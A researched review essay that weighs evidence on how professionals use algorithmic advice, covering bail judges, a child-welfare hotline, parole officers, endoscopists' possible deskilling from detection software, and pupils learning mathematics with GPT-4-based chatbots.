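### How far to trust the bail result

The estimates have a surprising implication. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those misbehaved. If the judges had released everyone, the estimated rate would have been only 14.7%. Simple arithmetic then puts the rate among the detained at about 9%, so judges would have jailed people who were safer, on average, than those they let go. (Releasing everyone would still have produced more misconduct in total, about 14.7 cases per 100 defendants compared with 13.2.)

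Either the judges were remarkably bad at choosing or the extended line ends too low. The 14.7% figure has a standard error of one point, and an error of that size would move the 9% by about six points, which is a reason for caution about the random release claim. The comparison with the software is better supported. When the economists extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and, for the rest, made the assumption least favourable to their conclusion, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the software.

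Weighting each type of misconduct by its cost to society hardly changed the result (91%). This check matters because judges might also have goals other than a low misconduct rate, and a judge who cares mainly about violent crime could look unskilled on a measure that counts missed court dates. The judges also didn't seem to be giving up accuracy for racial fairness. About a third of them had smaller gaps than the software between white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to misbehave, and the judges who predicted better tended to be the fairer ones.

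Luck doesn't explain the differences between judges either. The economists split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. Judges predicted from the earlier half to be one point worse than the software were, on average, about 0.7 points worse in the later half.

*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that misconduct hardly changed when judges followed more detention recommendations before elections. If the software predicts risk better than judges do, misconduct should have fallen. But the judges followed the recommendations more often only for a short time and mainly in high-risk cases, so any reduction may have been too small to detect.

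### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues classed judges as "high-skill" if they had less than a 90% probability of doing worse than the software, so that group probably includes some who did slightly worse. Defendants' misconduct rate was about 1.5 percentage points lower under the high-skill judges than under the software, and 3.5 points higher under the other judges.

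The better judges overrode the software about as often as the other group did, and for people with similar scores. Years of experience, sex, race, political party and having a law degree made no significant difference to which group a judge was in. Police work was the only background that did, with former officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

The economists then trained a model to imitate each group of judges, using only information the software also had. The two models performed almost identically, but the better judges did better than their model and the weaker judges did worse than theirs. The difference between the groups therefore seems to come from how judges use information the software lacks.

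The weaker judges were harder on defendants who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were more lenient than the better judges towards defendants whose reports noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a victim, which did predict misconduct.

The weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After hearing the case of a person arrested for a serious violent crime while on release for something else, they released unrelated defendants 5.6 percentage points less often over the next four shifts. The better judges' release rate didn't change significantly. The extra detentions brought no detectable fall in misconduct among the defendants still released.

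Part of the difference may come from the conditions judges set rather than from their skill at prediction. The better judges ordered drug and alcohol treatment 9 percentage points more often and supervision 13 points more often, and they relied less on money bail. If treatment or supervision itself keeps people out of trouble, some of these judges got better results by changing what defendants did, which the software could not do.

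Angelova and colleagues can estimate roughly what share of judges beat the software, but their estimates for most individual judges are too noisy to show reliably whether they do. A court therefore couldn't use these estimates to let only the better judges override the software.

### Overruling good advice

Most of these judges showed algorithm aversion by the usual definition, since they rejected advice that was better than their own judgement, but this doesn't mean they disliked algorithms. Release rates fell by 14 points where the recommendation changed from release to detention, so the judges did pay attention to it. They may have thought they knew something the software didn't, and nothing in their daily work would have corrected them.

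De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) point out in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnosis and algorithm aversion in forecasts of what people will do. In diagnosis, the right answer could in principle be known now, such as whether an engine is on fire. Even the best forecasts are often wrong, so people who use them will eventually see them fail and may give up on them, even if their own forecasts are worse.

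Evidence from other professions is mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite research in which hiring managers who often overrode a job test's recommendations ended up with worse staff. In another study, most of the doctors' departures from guidelines for an irregular heartbeat had no measurable medical justification. But doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less than other patients do, perhaps because they know when a guideline doesn't fit. Departing from a guideline takes a similar judgement to overruling an AI, though the guidelines themselves aren't AI.

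Bail is also an unusually easy setting for evaluating overrides, because the law gives judges one aim and the court can measure the outcome for everyone it releases. At sentencing, a judge may legitimately consider punishment as well as risk, so a decision that looks like a mistake by the software's standard may be what she intended.

### A hotline with faulty scores

In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave its child-abuse hotline staff a tool that scored each call from 1 to 20. The score reflected how likely the children were to be the subject of another report or to end up in foster care. Staff used it to help decide whether to investigate a family, which they call screening a case in. If the foster-care score was 18 or higher, the tool labelled the case a mandatory screen-in, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop it.

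For more than a year, a software fault gave some families the wrong score because database queries returned zeros in place of the recorded values. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with those the staff had seen. Most were the same or close, but some calls had been wrongly labeled mandatory, and others were missing the label when they should have had it.

Staff investigated 66% of all calls that carried the mandatory label and 57% of those that carried it by mistake. They were more sceptical of the false warnings but still followed most of them. Investigating a mislabelled call was not necessarily wrong, because a family whose correct score is 16 may well need a visit.

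Staff did much better when the displayed score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. For families who should have had the mandatory label, the investigation rate was about the same whatever score was displayed, even when it was more than 12 points too low. When the score was too high, staff noticeably corrected for it only at the very top of the scale.

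The staff could do this without suspecting the tool, because they had the caller's account and could open the county's records, which were correct even when the tool had misread them. A worker who saw a long history of earlier reports had a reason to investigate, whatever the score. This fits the laboratory finding that people reject wrong suggestions more often when they have their own way to check a case. The workers had also learned to screen calls before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well.

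The tool did influence which calls the county investigated. The share of calls investigated stayed at about 45%, probably because the county always investigates as many as it has staff for, but the share of investigations that led to a new case rose from 18% to 21%.

Investigators also tended to confirm the workers' corrections. Among families with displayed scores between 11 and 15, they opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the other families in that group. Some outcomes are missing here too, because nobody visited the families whom staff had screened out.

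The hotline had good conditions for human review. Staff could see information the tool had missed, and they needed a supervisor's approval only to reject its strongest warnings. That rule probably made false alarms harder to correct than missed cases, since workers could investigate a low-scoring family without approval. De-Arteaga and colleagues couldn't vary these conditions to find out which mattered, because they used old records.

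### The racial gap in investigations

In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) examined the same hotline between August 2016 and May 2018. They report that the gap between Black and white children's investigation rates was 9 percentage points under workers' decisions, compared with 20 points under a hypothetical policy of investigating every child with a score of 15 or more. The county never let the tool decide alone, so the 20-point gap was never observed in practice.

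| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 71% | 51% | 20 points |
| Staff with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 points |

The actual gap fell by only about two points after the tool arrived. Cheng and colleagues don't attribute the drop to the tool, because the county introduced it everywhere at once and other policies changed around the same time. Their stronger finding is that the gap would have been much wider if staff had followed the scores. The cut-off of 15 gives one of the widest gaps for that hypothetical policy, but the staff's gap was smaller at every cut-off the researchers tried between 10 and 20.

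Staff overrode the tool in both directions for both groups. Of all Black children in the data, they dropped 22% who would have been investigated under the tool alone and added 13% who would not. For white children, they dropped about 18% and, by subtraction, added nearly 20%. The overrides therefore lowered the investigation rate for Black children by about nine percentage points and raised it for white children by about two.

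To find out why, the researchers watched and interviewed 13 caseworkers and supervisors in 2021. Many thought the tool gave too much weight to a family's past contact with public services, because the county holds more data on people who use public clinics than on those who see private therapists. In one case, the tool gave a family the highest score, 20, largely because of the family's history, although the child was already in custody and an investigation would have achieved nothing. Some caseworkers deliberately took into account racial bias in who gets reported, while others said they never considered race. The interviews took place at least three years after the decisions in the data, so they only suggest why the gap was smaller.

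A smaller gap isn't necessarily better, because some groups of children may be in greater danger. Judged by the outcomes the researchers used, the tool alone would have been right for 51.0% of children, and the staff were right for 46.5%. An investigation counted as right if the child later entered foster care or was the subject of another report within two months.

Staff objected that these outcomes were poor measures of abuse. Separated parents sometimes report each other out of spite, and some children who haven't been abused go into care because they can't live with a parent. Staff were also trying to judge whether a child was safe now, not what would happen over two years. The decision itself can change the outcome, since only the county can place a child in foster care. These objections make the 4.5-point advantage hard to interpret, but they don't show that staff were better at spotting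 abuse.

In other places, human discretion has widened racial gaps. In Kentucky, Albright found that recommendations to release defendants without money bail increased the gap between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues, citing an early version of that research, give two reasons: judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more, and judges overrode them more often for Black defendants. Letting staff override the software therefore won't reliably make decisions fairer, because the effect depends on who overrides it and for whom.

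### Stricter and looser parole

In Georgia, software recommends how closely parole officers should supervise people released from prison. It scores each person from 1 to 10 and recommends standard supervision for scores up to 5, high supervision for 6 to 8 and specialised supervision for 9 and 10. In *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) looked at 8,352 people whose scores were next to a cut-off. Officers overrode the recommendation in about a quarter of these cases, choosing a stricter level for 1,254 people and a looser one for 941.

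Within three years, police had rearrested 55% of the people whose officers overrode the software to supervise them more strictly, compared with 62% of those whose officers followed it. After adjusting for differences between the groups, Assamidanov and Powell estimate that stricter supervision reduced rearrests by 5 to 8 percentage points. Looser supervision made no significant difference to rearrests. They conclude that officers' judgement is useful in both directions, because stricter overrides prevent crime and looser ones save staff time without increasing it.

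That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. According to the paper, the state assigned officers to parolees at random, which would have allowed a comparison between officers who override often and those who rarely do. But the main analysis compares parolees with one another, and officers don't choose at random whom to supervise more strictly. Assamidanov and Powell's checks show that officers picked more men and more people with violent records.

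The researchers argue that this makes their estimate too cautious, because officers would have chosen the riskier people. But some of their figures suggest the opposite. The people with stricter supervision were slightly older and had fewer previous arrests for felonies, property crimes and drug offences, all of which usually go with a lower chance of rearrest. The estimated benefit also shrank from 8 points to 5 as the researchers accounted for more differences, and it might shrink further if they could account for the rest.

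Even a real reduction wouldn't show that the officers had caught the software's mistakes. If closer supervision lowers anyone's chance of arrest, a stricter override would help even if officers chose people at random. To show that the officers chose well, researchers would need to know that closer supervision helped the people the officers picked more than it would have helped others with the same score. The result for looser supervision is more useful to an agency short of staff because, if it holds up, officers could safely spend less time on some people than the software recommends.

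### Is a person with AI better than AI alone?

Experiments avoid the problem of unseen outcomes. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured how well people and AI did separately and together. On average, people working with AI did significantly worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

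Combinations of people and AI often fell short when the task was to make a decision but showed more promise when it was to create something, according to MIT Sloan (2024), the three researchers' own business school. Combining the two was also more likely to help when people were better than the AI on their own. A person who knows more than the AI can usually tell when to ignore it, while someone who knows less may reject its best answers, as most of the bail judges seem to have done.

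Beating the better of the two is a demanding standard. Suppose a doctor is right 70% of the time, an AI 85%, and the two together 80%. The AI has raised the doctor's accuracy by ten points, but the pair is five points less accurate than the AI alone. If the hospital would never let the AI decide by itself, the relevant comparison is with the doctor's 70%, and the AI is worth having. If the hospital is considering letting the AI handle some cases alone, the doctor's review needs a justification other than accuracy.

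The average also covers very different tasks and systems, so it predicts little about any particular workplace. Laboratory tasks can leave out a reviewer's main advantage, knowing things the AI doesn't. The hotline workers heard the caller, and the better bail judges used details outside the points system well. In research on radiologists that Angelova and colleagues cite, AI predictions made decisions more accurate on average only when the radiologists also had information about the patient's background.

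The experiments are also old by the standards of AI. Under the break-even rule, a more accurate system is harder for a reviewer to improve on, unless she improves too or has information the system still lacks. In a small test of this in the bail study, Angelova and colleagues replaced the city's points system with a slightly more accurate machine-learning model that used the same information. The share of judges who did worse than the software rose from 90% to 95%. The standard error was six points, so it is unclear whether any of the 62 judges would still have beaten the software.

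## Do experienced professionals lose skill after working with AI?

The hotline workers in Pennsylvania who corrected their software's faulty scores had learned to screen calls before the software existed. If people like them lose such skills while working with AI, they will catch fewer of its errors. Researchers have tested for this loss most directly in doctors who look for growths in the bowel, and the two main studies, from Poland and Norway, had different results.

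### How a practised skill could fade

Skills fade without practice, as Bainbridge argued, but even a doctor who still practises may start to search differently when software marks suspicious spots on the screen, because she has a reason to wait for the marks. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, describes an experiment in which people's eyes travelled a significantly shorter distance over videos of the bowel when such software was on. The experiment didn't test whether this change carries over to days when the software is off. If it does, the doctor will miss growths that she would have recognised if she had looked at them.

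Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* that doctors who get used to AI lose some of their motivation, focus and sense of responsibility when they have to decide without it.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as that study, offer a more favourable account, which they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and turn their attention to other parts. In colonoscopy, for example, they might spend less effort on scanning each image and more on bringing every fold of the bowel into view. A test of the first skill alone would then show a loss and miss the gain. (Whether the loss matters is a separate question.)

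These causes should work at different speeds. An expert who stops practising probably loses her skill over months or years, and has to practise again to recover it. A lapse in attention could begin within weeks and end soon after someone removes the AI, which would make it closer to cognitive dependence than to deskilling.

### What a study has to measure

Testing people without AI before and after they use it isn't enough to show that AI caused a loss, because results can change for other reasons, such as a different mix of patients. Researchers also need a similar group who never use it. If *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the AI users' unassisted results before and after, and *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the comparison group's results at the same times, then

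loss due to AI = (*A*₁ − *A*₂) − (*C*₁ − *C*₂)

Suppose doctors who use AI go from finding growths in 28% of patients to 22%, while doctors elsewhere go from 28% to 25%. Only three points of the six-point drop would then be due to the AI.

The studies of experienced doctors in Poland, Norway and Japan all lack a group that never used AI, so they rely on adjusting for differences between patients to rule out other explanations. This works only for recorded differences.

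### The fall in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel and inspects the lining as she slowly withdraws it. She removes any adenomas she finds, which are growths that can turn into cancer. Her adenoma detection rate, the share of her colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma, is a good measure of her skill, and higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention. Detection software helps by drawing a box around anything on the screen that looks like a growth.

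Four Polish centres introduced AI software for colonoscopies in late 2021 as part of a trial. They switched it on or off depending on the date, so their endoscopists still did many colonoscopies without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared the unassisted colonoscopies from about three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre to give people time to get used to the software. All 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

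The detection rate fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648). At the old rate, the endoscopists would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. After the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before (odds ratio 0.69, confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

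Omer Ahmad, a doctor at University College London who wrote a commentary on the study, called it the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling, according to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*. The researchers were more careful, calling the study hypothesis-generating in their published reply to letters about it. Sánchez likewise classes the result as a "signal", one grade below "demonstrated".

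### Did the doctors change, or the patients?

If fewer of the later patients had adenomas, the detection rate could fall without any change in the endoscopists' skill. The later group included more men (45.4%, up from 38.0%), which should have raised the rate, since men have more adenomas. The later patients were also slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, which should have lowered the rate.

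Patients' ages can't explain much of the fall in detection. Endoscopists found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and in 14.8% of younger ones, a gap of about 21 points. The share of older patients would have had to drop by about 29 points to lower the overall rate by six points, but the median age changed by only three years, which suggests a much smaller shift.

Unrecorded differences between the patients in the two periods are harder to rule out. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. People from further down a waiting list may have been healthier. This is difficult to check because the records don't give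 the reason for the examination for more than a third of the patients in each period.

The results from days when the software was on also suggest that the patients changed. On those days the endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had without the software a few months earlier, though the difference could be due to chance. If the software helps at all, the rate should have risen. Either the later patients had fewer adenomas, or the endoscopists had become less careful even with the software on. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, some of the fall on days without AI was not due to lost skill.

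Budzyń and colleagues interpret the same numbers differently. Randomised trials usually find that detection software helps, but they suspect that some of this benefit exists only because the endoscopists in the control groups had already got worse from using AI. Zhou points out that supporting this would require checking whether the control groups in each trial had used AI before.

### Other objections to the Polish study

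Rates fell most at the centres where they were highest at the start. The later rates here come from subtracting the published counts for the first period from the totals.

| Centre | Before the software | After, without the software |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% |

This could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The five women among the endoscopists went from 37.5% to 22.4%, and the fourteen men from 25.2% to 22.4%, which also seems to fit that pattern. But regression to the mean should raise low results too, and both of the low centres fell a little. So it may explain why some centres fell more than others, but not why all four fell.

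The study also didn't record withdrawal time, which is how long the endoscopist spends inspecting the bowel while removing the scope. Zhou considers this important because withdrawal time could strongly affect detection. If the endoscopists hurried because they had more patients, the AI would not be the cause. But if they hurried because they had become used to the software's help, the shorter time would be part of the loss of skill. Recording withdrawal times would have shown whether they hurried, though not why.

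Critics also object that the study's other outcomes didn't fall significantly, which they find hard to square with a real loss of skill. But the average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell by a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same relative drop as in the detection rate. The drop wasn't statistically significant because the average is a noisier measure.

The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed level at about 0.06 per colonoscopy. But the endoscopists found only about 49 of them before the software was introduced and 41 afterwards, so the true rate could have changed by nearly half in either direction without the study detecting it. Advanced adenomas are also usually larger, and an endoscopist who had become slightly less attentive would probably miss small growths first.

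The speed of the change is a better reason to doubt that the endoscopists lost an ingrained skill. In the period that the researchers analysed, the 19 endoscopists did 734 colonoscopies with the software, about 39 each, and nearly as many without it. People with decades of experience seem unlikely to forget within a few months what an adenoma looks like while still practising without AI on many days. If the fall was real, a change in attention or effort explains it better than lack of practice.

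### No clear change in Norway

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. (Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.) Each endoscopist worked first without detection software, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. Six were experienced, with more than 1,000 earlier colonoscopies, and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000.

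The outcome was the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp (a growth of any type) of 5 millimetres or more. This is easier to record than the adenoma detection rate, which requires a laboratory to examine the tissue.

The experienced endoscopists found such a polyp in 28.3% of patients before they had the software, 26.7% while they used it and 27.2% after they stopped. The change between the first and last phases was not significant (odds ratio 0.93, 0.76–1.12). Three of the six did worse in the last phase than in the first, and three did better.

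Less experienced endoscopists did benefit from the software while they had it, with their rate rising from 31.9% to 39.5%. After the software was gone, their rate was 36.3%, still higher than at the start, but partly because two of the seven, who had above-average rates from the start, did just over half of the colonoscopies in the last phase. Once Pedersen and colleagues allowed for who did each procedure, the apparent gain almost disappeared, with an odds ratio between the first and last phases of 1.03 (0.79–1.34).

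### Do the two results conflict?

| | Poland | Norway, experienced group |
|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | 19 | 6 |
| Outcome | At least one adenoma of any size | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Second test without AI | On AI-free days, while still using AI on others | After giving up the AI |
| Unassisted colonoscopies | 795 before, 648 after | 1,075 before, 1,045 after |
| Detection rate | 28.4% to 22.4% | 28.3% to 27.2% |
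| Odds ratio (95% interval) | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |

The Norwegian result is compatible with a moderate loss. At the lower end of its interval, an odds ratio of 0.76, a rate of 28.3% would fall to about 23%. At the upper end of the Polish interval, 0.89, the same rate would fall by only about two points. A true loss of between two and five points would therefore fit both studies. The two odds ratios differ by about 1.8 standard errors, a gap that chance alone could produce, but not often.

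They also measure different things. A loss that affected only the smallest growths would lower the Polish rate but not the Norwegian one, which excludes polyps under 5 millimetres. The Norwegian measure depends on endoscopists' own estimates of polyp size, which vary a lot between doctors. But it includes sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that can also lead to cancer and that the Polish rate excludes. In their reply to letters, the Polish researchers agreed that the loss could be greater for these lesions because they are harder to spot, but had no data to test this.

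Pedersen and colleagues think timing is the main difference between the studies. The Polish endoscopists were still using the software on other days when the researchers measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegians had stopped. The loss in Poland may therefore have been temporary, disappearing once people stop using AI. The experienced Norwegians did their last-phase colonoscopies an average of about four months after those with the software, which would have given them time to recover. Neither study tested people soon after they stopped using the software and again later, which would be needed to show this.

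The Norwegian endoscopists may also have been less likely to lose skill because they didn't rely much on the software. The experienced group found no more polyps with it than without it. Some endoscopists disliked its sound signal, and false alarms could be tiring.

### How much the Norwegian study can rule out

Every Norwegian endoscopist went through the phases in the same order, so the effect of the software is mixed up with the effect of time. Someone who loses skill through AI but improves through ordinary experience could show no change. This is a serious problem for the less experienced group, whose last-phase colonoscopies came on average about two years after their first in the study. It matters less for doctors who had already done more than 1,000 colonoscopies.

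The last phase also had limited data. Three of the seven less experienced endoscopists did only 17, 25 and 14 colonoscopies in it, too few to judge them individually. The experienced group did about as many as in the first phase, but one member did only 47, and their rate rose from 14.3% to 27.7%. Without this endoscopist, the experienced group's rate would have fallen from 29.6% to 27.2%, a drop of 2.4 points instead of 1.1. This shows how much the average of six people depends on each of them, though dropping one person after seeing the results isn't a fair test.

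Changes in the patients work in the other direction. In the last phase, fewer of the experienced group's patients came for a follow-up after an earlier polyp or cancer (8.0%, down from 11.4%). Endoscopists found a larger polyp in about half of those patients, but in only a quarter of those who came because of symptoms. This shift alone would lower the detection rate by roughly 0.8 percentage points, which is most of the observed fall. The odds ratio of 0.93 isn't adjusted for the shift, because the researchers' adjusted analysis included only factors that passed an initial statistical screen, and for this group the phase did not pass.

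The Norwegian study gives good reason to doubt that experienced endoscopists suffer a large and lasting loss of skill, but it can't rule out a small or temporary one.

### Three years in a Japanese hospital

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, observed one Japanese centre from 2021 to 2023. The centre installed detection software in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between rooms with and without it. After matching patients with similar characteristics, the researchers compared 2,356 colonoscopies done with the software to 2,356 done without it. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 endoscopists performed these colonoscopies.

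To follow skill over time, the researchers used a method called cumulative summation, which keeps a running total of how far results are above or below a target. In its simplest form, with a target rate of 25%, each colonoscopy that finds an adenoma adds 0.75 to the total and each one that doesn't subtracts 0.25. The total rises if an endoscopist does better than the target and falls if she does worse.

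Endoscopists who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the software was introduced continued to improve in rooms without it. Those who had started below 25% showed no significant change in those rooms. Neither group got worse, although they had far longer to become dependent on the software than endoscopists in Poland.

An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this the first robust evidence that long-term use doesn't deskill endoscopists. That claim is too strong, because the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software. As Pedersen and colleagues note, endoscopists may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss of skill. The editorial mentions that the study covered a single centre and included no beginners, and that some of the researchers had helped develop the software. It also says that the fall in Poland was greatest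 among less experienced endoscopists, which is wrong because that study included only experienced ones.

*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, points out that endoscopists in the rooms without the software found significantly more of the larger adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers. It suggests that the software may distract endoscopists with trivial growths, so that they miss serious ones. If so, the adenoma detection rate is a poor guide to what matters for patients. But endoscopists should rarely miss an invasive cancer, so sicker patients may have ended up in the rooms without the software. In that case the matching failed, and the comparison is also weaker evidence of the endoscopists' skill.

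### Trainees who learned with the software

Software that marks growths could also teach people to see them. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six new endoscopists at one Polish centre, three trained with detection software and three without. It examined the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each did alone, without AI, after finishing at least 500 under supervision.

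The endoscopists who had trained with the software found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. They also found sessile lesions more often (12.5% against 7.1%) and took about a minute longer to withdraw the camera, though withdrawal times were missing for 38% of the colonoscopies. The researchers suspect that false alarms helped, because trainees who had to check every box the software drew got into the habit of looking carefully.

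The confidence interval for the difference in detection, 2.9 to 7.6 points, overstates how certain the result is. It is calculated as if the 6,000 colonoscopies were independent, but the comparison is between two groups of three endoscopists. Earlier research cited by Orzeszko and colleagues found detection rates from 14% to 36% among trainees, so two groups of three could easily differ by five points even without any effect from the software. The endoscopists also had several different mentors, and the researchers had no record of their detection rates during training.

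The trainees in this study had no established skill to lose, so it doesn't contradict the Polish study of experienced endoscopists. It does show that someone can work with an AI and still learn to do the task without it, at least when the AI only points at things and the trainee still has to judge them. Evidence on learners in other fields is less encouraging.

### What pilots and accountants forgot

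Aviation has used automation for much longer than medicine has. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), citing a 2014 study by Casner and colleagues, reports that pilots who rely on automation keep most of their manual flying skill. But they get worse at keeping track of the situation, working out what has failed and deciding what to do next, and their minds wander more.

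In their reply to letters, the Polish researchers draw a different lesson from aviation, citing a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that too much automation has weakened pilots' manual skills. Both lessons could be true if those skills decline without disappearing.

Reviewing AI suggestions depends more on mental skills than physical ones. Detection software doesn't steer the camera, so an endoscopist practises the physical part of a colonoscopy as much as before. If endoscopists lose skills the way pilots do, they should still be able to reach the end of the bowel but become worse at searching it. The Polish data are too sparse to test this, because endoscopists failed to complete only four of the 795 earlier colonoscopies and eight of the 648 later ones.

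The comparison with pilots is limited because an autopilot flies the plane, while detection software only adds boxes to a picture that the endoscopist still has to watch. Pilots may also have relied on automation for years, whereas the endoscopists in Poland had used the software for only a few months.

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated accounting system for more than ten years. When they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The system didn't use AI, but the accountants had stopped doing that work entirely, as they would if an AI took it over.

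Research on other technologies is mixed. Margondai and colleagues cite a study in which people who regularly used satellite navigation had worse spatial memory, and lost more of it over three years. They also cite an analysis of 57 studies covering more than 400,000 older adults, in which those who used more technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. This analysis doesn't settle much about professional skills, because older people whose minds are still sharp may be more likely to use technology, and someone without cognitive impairment can still forget how to read a map.

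### What professionals fear

Lenharo reports a 2026 survey of US health-care workers in which 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. The survey can help a hospital anticipate how staff will react to a new system, but it doesn't measure how well anyone works without AI.

Workers may also misjudge their own ability, as participants in the heart-sound experiment did when they lost confidence in answers that were no worse than before. A physician could fear that she is losing her skill when she is only comparing herself with a machine. An endoscopist could also lose skill without noticing, because she usually doesn't find out when she misses an adenoma.

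News coverage may add to the worry. Lenharo writes that the Polish study shows how quickly AI can erode human abilities, a stronger claim than the researchers make, and doesn't mention the Norwegian trial published two weeks earlier. The article also describes a trial in which software engineers learned less from a coding task when they used an AI assistant, but that trial didn't test whether people lose skills they already have.

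## Do people who learn with AI acquire the skill to check it?

The trainee endoscopists in Poland learned well with software that marked possible growths and left them to judge each one. A chatbot can do a learner's whole task, including the part meant to teach them something. Researchers have tested what people learn with chatbots in school mathematics, programming, reading and essay writing.

### Why practice scores can rise while learning falls

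People learn many skills by trying something, getting it wrong and working out why. A programmer who sees an error message has to understand what her program is doing before she can fix it, and that understanding later helps her spot the same fault in AI-written code. If an assistant gives her working code at the start, she can finish the task without understanding the code.

Her practice results can still look excellent, because they measure what she and the AI produced together. Suppose a pupil can solve a share *s* of her practice problems, the AI can solve a share *q*, and she copies its answer on a share *c* of them. Her practice score is

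*P* = *c*·*q* + (1 − *c*)·*s*

Copying raises a pupil's score whenever the AI is more accurate than she is, and the weakest pupils gain most. But she practises on only 1 − *c* of the problems. If *s* is 30% and *q* is 90%, copying half the answers doubles her score to 60% and halves her practice. An accuracy of 90% is realistic for schoolwork. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) cites tests from 2024 in which two Chinese chatbots did about that well on homework questions and mock exams.

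### School mathematics in Turkey

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested this with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024). In each of four 90-minute sessions, the teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils solved practice problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

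Some classes practised with only their books and notes. Others also had GPT Base, a chat program built on OpenAI's GPT-4 that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The remaining classes had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but was instructed to give hints and never the full solution. Teachers had also given it the correct answers and common mistakes. The scores reported here for the two AI groups are the average of the classes without AI plus the estimated effects.

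| | Practice | Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

Compared with pupils without AI, those using GPT Base scored 48% higher in practice but 17% lower in the exam. Those using GPT Tutor scored more than twice as high in practice but no better in the exam. GPT Tutor's hints seem to have prevented the harm without helping pupils learn more.

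When Bastani and colleagues asked GPT Base for the answer to each practice problem ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. Pupils more likely copied its answers without trying to follow them than learned faulty methods from its mistakes. Their most common message to it was a request for the answer. GPT Base's arithmetic errors also lowered their practice scores about as much as its reasoning errors did, although pupils of that age should catch arithmetic errors more easily. If pupils had learned its faulty methods, they should have done worse on the exam problems that matched its faulty reasoning, and there was no clear sign of this.

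Of the trials of learners, this one comes closest to showing whether they check an AI's work. The pupils had their notes beside them and the practice counted towards their grades, but they still handed in the AI's mistakes. The results don't show whether they couldn't find the errors or didn't try.

The pupils also misjudged how much they had learned. Those with GPT Base didn't think they had done worse in the exam, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better. A learner who feels that the AI is helping may therefore be wrong.

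### Developers and an unfamiliar library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a similar test on professionals. Tamkin works at Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, and Shen did the research on an Anthropic fellowship. The main result is unfavourable to companies that sell coding assistants, so bias in Anthropic's favour is less of a worry than usual.

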